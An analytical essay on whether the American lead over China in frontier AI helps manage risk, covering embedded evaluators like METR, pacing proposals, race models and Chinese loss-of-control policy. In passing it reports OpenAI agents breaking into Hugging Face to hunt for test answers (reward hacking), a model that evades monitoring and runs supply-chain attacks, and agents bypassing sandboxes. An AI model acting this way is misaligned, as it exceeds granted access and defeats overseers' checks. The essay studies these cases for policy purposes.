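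The state pays for most of the safety work China does have. China's largest safety institutions are government bodies or have government backing, but none works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also develops its own models. CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, began in February 2025 as a network of people who already had jobs at universities and other institutes, with no separate budget or staff.

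State money can pay for good research, as the laboratory's tests of self-replication and other risks showed. It is less suited to questions that officials do not yet take seriously. According to the essay, ideas about AI risk that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction in 2019, but American and British researchers could work on them with private donations. METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A similar Chinese organisation would have great trouble raising the money.

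Still, some Chinese companies are working on the problem. In October the newsletter AI Safety in China covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking by its agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend, and OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. DeepSeek evidently learned about this problem, from its own models or others', without being in the lead.

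Comparing countries also hides large differences between companies. Concordia AI rates 47 frontier models on capability and safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that most of the American advantage in safety disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out. Those two companies also lead on capability, so the ratings fit the idea that developers at the front see more danger and respond to it. But the other American companies could draw on the same evaluators and donor-funded research, and on average they did only a little better than Chinese ones. How much a company chooses to invest in safety probably matters more than the country it is in. The ratings also measure the safety of finished models, which is only indirect evidence of how early their developers noticed risks.

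### What the American government learns

American officials have learned about these risks mostly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to carry out independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes, but the agreement is voluntary.

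The government can also test models itself. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before their public release. These tests can reveal a good deal about a finished model, but they start when a company has something to release, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face break-in. A government that tests only models intended for release will see the most advanced systems late and will never see some of them.

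Evaluators who work inside a company can see such models earlier. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
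|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can remove some material and evaluators can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. This makes it sound more like official oversight than it is, because bank inspectors work for the regulator, while METR's staff work for a non-profit that Anthropic chose. METR's staff report their findings to the public, so American officials learn no more from them than any other reader does, unless they have a separate arrangement.

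METR's study of research speed shows how much of the evidence a developer shares with an evaluator can be kept from the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and used its internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work was separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they ideally should.

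Some of what METR did publish is hard to interpret. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being around 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but METR considers this very weak evidence. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. A government official would need the missing evidence to decide whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

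Anthropic's public documents have been more definite than its private ones. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

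METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Officials who relied on the public report would not have learned this until November.

Outside review can at least improve what a company publishes. After an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. A government could still find it hard to use such reviews to compare companies. In a pilot early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models, as Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes, but each could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR writes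 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Britain is the best evidence that a state's ability to see frontier risks depends more on access to models than on having a leading developer of its own. It has no developer at the frontier, but AISI tested Astra before release and found its supply-chain attacks. The European Union is in much the same position, and it requires developers that have signed its code of practice to report on the riskiest models. Either may know things about an American model that the American government would miss if it asked for less information.

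### What a trailing state can learn without a lead

Chinese officials could read METR's findings on 5 November, the same day as American officials. They can also read the system cards, which describe how Astra evades monitoring, and OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, which sets out what its agents did and which warnings its staff missed.

These reports can arrive in time to be useful. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking abilities in June, so developers 4 to 7 months behind would reach the same level between October and January. OpenAI published its incident report on 26 August, which would give those developers one to five months to read about the behaviour before their own models were capable enough to repeat it. Xu's advice to speed up until Chinese developers can feel the risks would shorten that period.

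People learn less about these risks from using the released models. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. The model's tendency to do so could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT service. A researcher in China or the United States who used ChatGPT every day could therefore see almost none of the behaviour that alarmed OpenAI.

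The strongest reason to think that followers will see less is that the leaders deliberately withhold some of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge how fast AI is progressing, because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. But he defends the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the details means that Chinese developers are asked to accept a competitor's warning without seeing the best evidence for it, and some of them already distrust that competitor.

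Trailing developers could produce some evidence of their own. OpenAI attributes the break-in to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. A trailing developer could recreate those conditions with many copies of a model it already has, record both failed and successful attempts, and share the results with its government. This would probably cost far less than training a model to match Astra, but the developer would need to isolate the agents better than OpenAI did.

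## Does being ahead let a state manage the risks?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes the best-known argument that being ahead lets a state manage the risks. He wants developers to slow frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. He argues that developers in democracies can do this because they are ahead of China, but that the size of their lead limits how far they can slow down.

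### Amodei's rule

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when people were already proposing one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he likens studying them for lessons about control to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are good enough to learn from. If slowing down gained "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to work on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

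He also warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. These agents would be more capable than those that broke into Hugging Face, but no better behaved.

His plan has three steps. First, developers give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, as Anthropic has since done with METR. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they develop AI. Third, their governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. The difficulty with China arises at the second step. Qian quotes his warning that if the companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore says democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give themselves "breathing room", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO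 calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He considers a global agreement to pause unlikely, so in practice he relies heavily on the lead.

The American lead is about seven months, shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. Suppose American developers at full speed would reach a critical level in 12 months, the upper end of his range. Chinese developers, seven months behind and keeping their present pace, would reach it in month 19. If the Americans delayed by a year, they would reach it in month 24, five months after the Chinese; a two-year delay would put them 17 months behind. By his rule, the United States can gain only about seven months by itself. To gain a year or two, it would need China to slow down as well, or a lead roughly 1.7 to 3.4 times as long.

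### What happens to Chinese developers if American ones slow down

That calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is probably wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Its writer would add about two months to the measured lead because American companies hold back their best models for longer.

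Slower American progress would therefore leave Chinese developers less to copy, though how much this would slow them is uncertain. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. A rough calculation could assume that Chinese developers keep their present pace while they are behind, but slow to 1/1.9 of the full American pace once they draw level and have nobody to follow.

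| American delay | Americans reach the critical level | Chinese reach it at their present pace | Chinese reach it if they slow on drawing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 19 | Month 19 |
| 7 months | Month 19 | Month 19 | Month 19 |
| 1 year | Month 24 | Month 19 | Month 23–24 |
| 2 years | Month 36 | Month 19 | Month 27 |

On these assumptions, a one-year delay ends in a near tie, and a two-year delay puts China about nine months ahead. So ChinaTalk has a good case that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. Of the "year or two" Amodei mentions, a delay of one year may be possible without an agreement, but two years probably is not.

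The same article considers a different policy: American labs keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the countries might hardly change. But the delay does little to reduce the danger from models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

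### Export controls as a safety measure

If the lead limits how long democracies can slow down, a policy that lengthens it also gives them more time for safety work. For this reason, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began as a national security measure, became part of the argument about AI safety. Amodei had already made the connection in January 2026, in a long essay that called for chip controls, safety research and transparency rules together, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Similarly, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the think tank Institute for Progress, argues for extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks" and to strengthen the country's position in negotiations.

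The institute has also estimated how much time such controls could provide. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months of that through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. Chip controls protect the 13-month lead, and measures against distillation could restore the lost 6.5 months. If both worked perfectly, the lead would cover a one-year slowdown but not a two-year one.

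Defences against distillation will not work perfectly. Anthropic has reported early signs that its defences cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Intermediaries in China resell access to Claude, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. An American company can hide its model's reasoning, but customers can still see most of the actions the model takes while it writes and tests code. Coding is the basis of both hacking and automated AI research, so Chinese labs may be copying most successfully in the area that most worries American developers.

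Chip controls may also weaken over time. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an opinion piece from July, argues that export restrictions work for a while but encourage alternative suppliers, who then stay in business. Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier of chips, although its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Theft could end the lead much sooner. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets. American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state, and he lists time to improve their security as one of the benefits of pacing.

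### Racing to the Precipice

A much older argument supports the idea that a bigger lead makes a leader safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

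A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. The teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two, written Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer. So the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking:

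s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. Its AI would then have less than a 10% chance of working, so its expected payoff would be about 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), which is also 0.1, so it has no reason to reduce its safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with just under 0.2, which is better than the 0.12 it could expect from losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.8 and the same enmity, it could be completely safe.

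This is a simple form of Amodei's argument, but in the formula safety also depends on enmity. Halving enmity to 0.4 makes the leader as safe as doubling its lead. A policy that increases both the lead and enmity may not make the leader any safer. If export controls raised the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the safety level would still be 0.5. Whether export controls raise enmity that much is an empirical question outside the model.

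The formula also depends on the nearest rival, even if it is in the same country. OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level, so the gap between the top two teams is close to zero even though the leading country is months ahead. Enmity is presumably lower between two American companies than between two states, which reduces the risk. Still, a national lead gives a company little room to slow down when its closest competitor is in the same city. Amodei addresses this in his plan by asking companies in democracies to coordinate, and he acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

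### Does knowing a rival's strength make the race more dangerous?

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that giving teams more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk is 0% if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

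Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have little reason to cut corners on safety, because doing so improves their chance of winning too little to justify the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, so a very dangerous winner has to be a weak team that happened to face an even weaker one. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams that find they are nearly equal will cut corners as readily as two weak ones. Public information can therefore increase the danger, though it can be the safer condition when both enmity and the maximum capability are low.

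If this result held in the real race, publishing estimates of the Chinese lag would have drawbacks as well as benefits, since a gap of a few months might encourage both sides to take risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that the earlier model leaves out luck. In their model, the state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. If its performance is better by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a small advantage matters.

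With an advantage of 0.4, the leader has a 60% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 10. A laggard that gives up 0.4 of safety to draw level therefore raises its chance from 40% to 50% when m is 1, but from 2% to 50% when m is 10. Cutting corners is much more tempting when small advantages decide the race than when luck plays a large part.

Public knowledge then leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart and more if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. To illustrate the danger of ignorance, they use the Manhattan Project, which favoured speed partly because the American government did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known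 the Germans would fail.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers know what produces progress, which describes much recent work on frontier models. The race would be even more decisive if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a permanent one. But so far, losing developers have matched the winner within months, so being first has not been very decisive.

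The models also differ on whether a larger gap is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if a laggard is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. But in a 2021 model from the same group, as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The title of a 2026 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, states a finding that points the same way. These results suggest that keeping the lead "as large as possible" is safest against a rival that does not feel very threatened by it.

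A rival might well feel threatened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could place itself above all others. It also notes that scholars since Thucydides have seen shifts of power as a cause of war. Democracies may want a lead to gain time, but Beijing could see it as the start of a decisive advantage. The paper counts loss of control as a further risk of an AI arms race.

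### What American developers and their government have done with the lead

The models assume that a leader with time to spare uses it for safety. Evidence from 2026 only modestly supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, but the pauses whose length is known were short.

| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
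| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, reported 31 August | Outside hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

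Two weeks is about 4% of the year that Amodei hopes to gain, and about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. The September pause covered more work, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later. The companies paused to repair specific problems, after security failures or warnings about a particular model. Neither tried to slow development in general for as long as the lead would allow.

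Even so, the pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks without losing its place. Parrack adds that OpenAI's forced pauses and abandoned release have together set it back by weeks to months, and that the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might slow development little or not at all overall. That is plausible, though a setback holds back one company while its rivals carry on.

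Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's original promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei applied the same rule to countries seven months later. The rule has the same weakness for Anthropic, whose closest competitors are so near that it may seldom have the lead it would need to pause.

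*Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot easily see whether their rivals have stopped, they fall into a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to give up. Embedded evaluators could help by letting a company confirm that a competitor had slowed down. But they work only in companies that admit them, and so far no Chinese developer has done so.

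President Trump has refused to use the US lead to slow AI development. On 21 September 2026 he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat, and he then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). He accepts that the United States is ahead, but he treats the lead as something the country must not lose, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, similarly said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

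Amodei and Sacks agree on the size of the lead but disagree about how to use it. Amodei thinks developers can use the six to nine months to work on safety, while Sacks thinks the lead is too small to give any of it up. In the Business Standard article, a scholar of international relations and technology disputes the premise behind Sacks's view, arguing that slowing American development would slow China's as well. The scholar also argues that unregulated AI threatens American security more than a surge in Chinese capability would.

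### How large a lead would be enough?

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should first get further ahead, through stricter export controls and measures against distillation, and would then be more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implied answer is the further the better. If so, "get ahead first" can be used indefinitely to argue against regulating the speed of development.

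She thinks the required lead keeps growing because it depends more on fear than on measurement. People who accept that Chinese models are behind often cite another Chinese strength that might soon close the gap. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack. Many point to Chinese researchers returning home from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing so in 2025. Others cite China's data, although labs in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

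Her argument fits a finding that Emery-Xu and colleagues credit to the 2021 model from Stafford's group: a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk. If American officials believe that China is closer than it is, they may accept more danger to stay ahead, much as the builders of the atomic bomb did. Some caution about the size of the lead is reasonable, because benchmarks miss things, estimates of the lag range from three to eight months, and a government that slowed down because of a wrong estimate would find it hard to recover.

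Amodei's figures also imply a partial answer to her question. If the goal is a year of extra time and Chinese progress continues unchanged, the lead must be at least 12 months. If Chinese developers depend on American ones as heavily as ChinaTalk believes, the present lead may almost be enough. A government could adopt such a figure in advance and commit to slowing down once independent testers confirm that the lead has reached it. No government has made such a commitment, and without one, Qian's suspicion that the target will keep changing is hard to dismiss.

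Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a single number could adequately measure a lead. He agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead concerns, and why model scores should count for more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. He asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all those other sources of strength, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. A lead protects a country against its rivals' AI, but it helps with the risks from the country's own AI only if the country uses the time well.

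### Spending the lead on speed

A state can widen its lead by slowing its rivals or by speeding up its own development. Speeding up could include recursive self-improvement, which is one of the dangers that persuaded Amodei to call for pacing.

Suppose again that a critical level is 12 months away for American developers and 19 months away for Chinese ones. If the Americans double their speed, they reach it in 6 months and their lead grows from 7 months to 13, but they have half as much time to prepare before their own models become dangerous.

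Amodei's reasoning about bacteria offers a respectable defence of this approach. If safety researchers learn most from the most advanced models, as he argues, then time just before the critical level is worth more than time now. A country could run ahead, stop just short of that level and spend its 13 months there, which would give it the year that he wants. Its developers would have to recognise the level in time and then stop, which requires better measurement and far more restraint than either company has shown. Anthropic and METR could not agree in the autumn of 2026 on whether research at Anthropic had already reached double speed, and the companies' longest known pauses lasted weeks.

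Amodei does not recommend this course, and says that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for legislation, one of which would set a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely. Zvi Mowshowitz still finds Amodei's position awkward, objecting in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. Anthropic would answer that a careful company at the front can set a standard for the rest, and its early adoption of embedded evaluators is some evidence for that. But the same company sets the pace that its competitors have to match.

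Parrack suggests that the United States could keep its lead without doing research as fast as possible. He values its advantage over China in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one, more than a few months' lead in research. The United States could use some of its computing power to do research as fast as China, or twice as fast, and devote the rest to safety, security and ordinary use. It could even let its research lead shrink for a while, because it would have the means to rebuild it.

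This is a stronger position than measuring the lead in months, but it depends on Chinese labs not pooling their computing power. He estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, so four such Chinese labs together would have slightly more than any one American company. He considers this objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail while the United States is slowing down. American companies could pool their resources too, but they would face the legal obstacles that already make it hard for them to agree on a pace.

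### Models that follow a few months later

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, and a lead gives the United States no control over what people do with those models. 80,000 Hours advises readers to expect whatever worries them about the best American models to appear in Chinese models about six months later. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects that, unless somebody intervenes, open models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose today's frontier risks. Chip controls can delay the training of such models, but they do little about copies already in circulation.

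The race models point to the same difficulty. In the simplest version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the world is safe if the winner is careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect safety too, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows relative to the winner's. A loser that releases an open-weight model months later still has a great deal of influence on safety, because anyone can run the model without safeguards.

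A lead still helps if people use it to prepare. While only American developers have models that can find a certain kind of software flaw, they can help companies repair those flaws before an open model makes them easy to exploit. Fist and colleagues therefore want governments to support technologies that help society withstand disruption from AI. Parrack argues that America's advantage in computing power could let it run several AI defenders for every attacker China deploys. These measures address misuse and hostile states most directly, but better-defended networks would also be harder for a runaway agent to enter.

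The time for this preparation comes out of the same lead that Amodei wants to use to slow down. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and slow down by five, while Chinese developers continue at their present pace. The Americans gain five more months to make their own model safe before it reaches the critical level. Once it does, defenders have two months instead of seven before a Chinese model with similar abilities appears.

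## How do governments describe the risk, and why do the accounts differ?

Chinese officials first set out a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, two years before Eric Xu suggested that developers in China might not be able to perceive such risks. They have repeated the warning every year since, often more explicitly than the American government. But they mostly describe loss of control as a future possibility, and they have not proposed slowing AI development because of it.

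### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's fullest official account is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has appeared in a new version each September. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, guides the work. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the 2024 version could not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

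The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website described as a guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer write that the proposed remedies include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures work only if someone notices the problem in time and can reach the machine.

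The regulator published the 2026 version on 14 September, three days before Xu spoke. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that the new version describes AI as increasingly capable of doing tasks on people's behalf, interacting with the physical world and engaging in deception. AI has these abilities now, whereas the earlier scenario was about the future.

The framework is not binding. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, both under the regulator, published the 2025 version with help from universities, laboratories and companies. Sheehan and Singer think the two bodies wrote it mainly for a domestic audience, partly because they released it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. If so, the framework is more likely to reflect what Chinese experts believe than what diplomats want foreigners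 to hear.

It also tends to lead to rules. Within four months of the first version, TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards, and some of those standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

Huawei is among the companies named in the 2025 acknowledgements, so Xu's company contributed to a document describing loss of control a year before his remarks. Helping with a list of nearly thirty risks does not show that Huawei's leaders worried about loss of control, but people at the company knew of the idea.

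### Rules for AI agents

The clearest official recognition of a present risk is in China's rules for agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind worldwide.

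"Operational loss of control" refers to something more ordinary than a machine competing with humanity for power. It would presumably include an agent that deleted the wrong files and ignored an instruction to stop. Chinese officials who describe loss of control as a present risk may therefore mean something much less drastic than American developers do.

On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, came closer to the American meaning. She urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack production systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that a senior official at the agency also warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents.

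### Xi Jinping, Chen Yixin and *Qiushi*

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 has more political authority than any of these documents, though it created no rule. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the speech alongside similar statements. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, so it had reason to choose the most encouraging passages.

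Xi gave the Shanghai speech four days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so he was not responding to that admission. He had already warned a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks. In Shanghai he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which the *Wall Street Journal* took as a criticism of American controls on chip exports.

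State security minister Chen Yixin published an essay in a government outlet on 13 September. Chen heads China's main security agency, so the essay indicates official thinking, but it has no legal force. He called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. He also listed threats to Communist Party rule, data security and the military.

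Most of Chen's fears concern AI in the hands of an adversary. He would still worry about an American model that obeyed its American operators perfectly. His essay also suggests that a government can be alarmed by the most capable models without having them.

The strongest warning came on 16 November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase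 translated as "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

Other writing on *Qiushi*'s website shows how much Party publications can differ. In June the site carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a group of essays from *Red Flag Manuscripts*. One contributor, Yang Jianlei, called panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could lead to "strategic misjudgement". He described AI as a tool without consciousness and said China still depended on others for advanced chips.

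A month later, after the Hugging Face break-in, the website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on who should take the blame if AI runs out of control. In it, Zhong Yan wrote that a growing number of people now regard loss of control as a real risk. The journal's November warning therefore had some precedent, and it matters mainly because of where it appeared.

| Text | Authority | How it treats loss of control |
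|---|---|---|
| Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Non-binding guidance from the CAC's standards bodies | A future possibility |
| Framework, 2026 | As above | Describes deception and independent action as growing now |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Issued by the CAC and two other government bodies | A present operational risk |
| Mandatory agent standard | In drafting; binding if adopted | Concerns products already in use |
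| Xi's speech, July 2026 | The country's leader; sets direction but not rules | Something to prevent |
| Chen's essay, September 2026 | A minister's signed article | Secondary to foreign use of AI against China |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | The Party's theory journal; possibly its own view | A future threat to human survival |

### The American, European and British accounts

President Trump's statements in 2026 were less consistent. On 14 September, the day the Chinese regulator published its new framework, he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. He added that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. In November he said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

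His administration's actions also changed. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* called 2025 "a dead year for safety" because the new administration wanted to deploy AI quickly. As late as March 2026, the speaker said, its officials would have thought it mad to suggest that they would soon try to hold back an American model for safety reasons.

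American agencies have been more specific about hacking. In December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. This advice responds to a capability and barely addresses whether a model might use it without permission.

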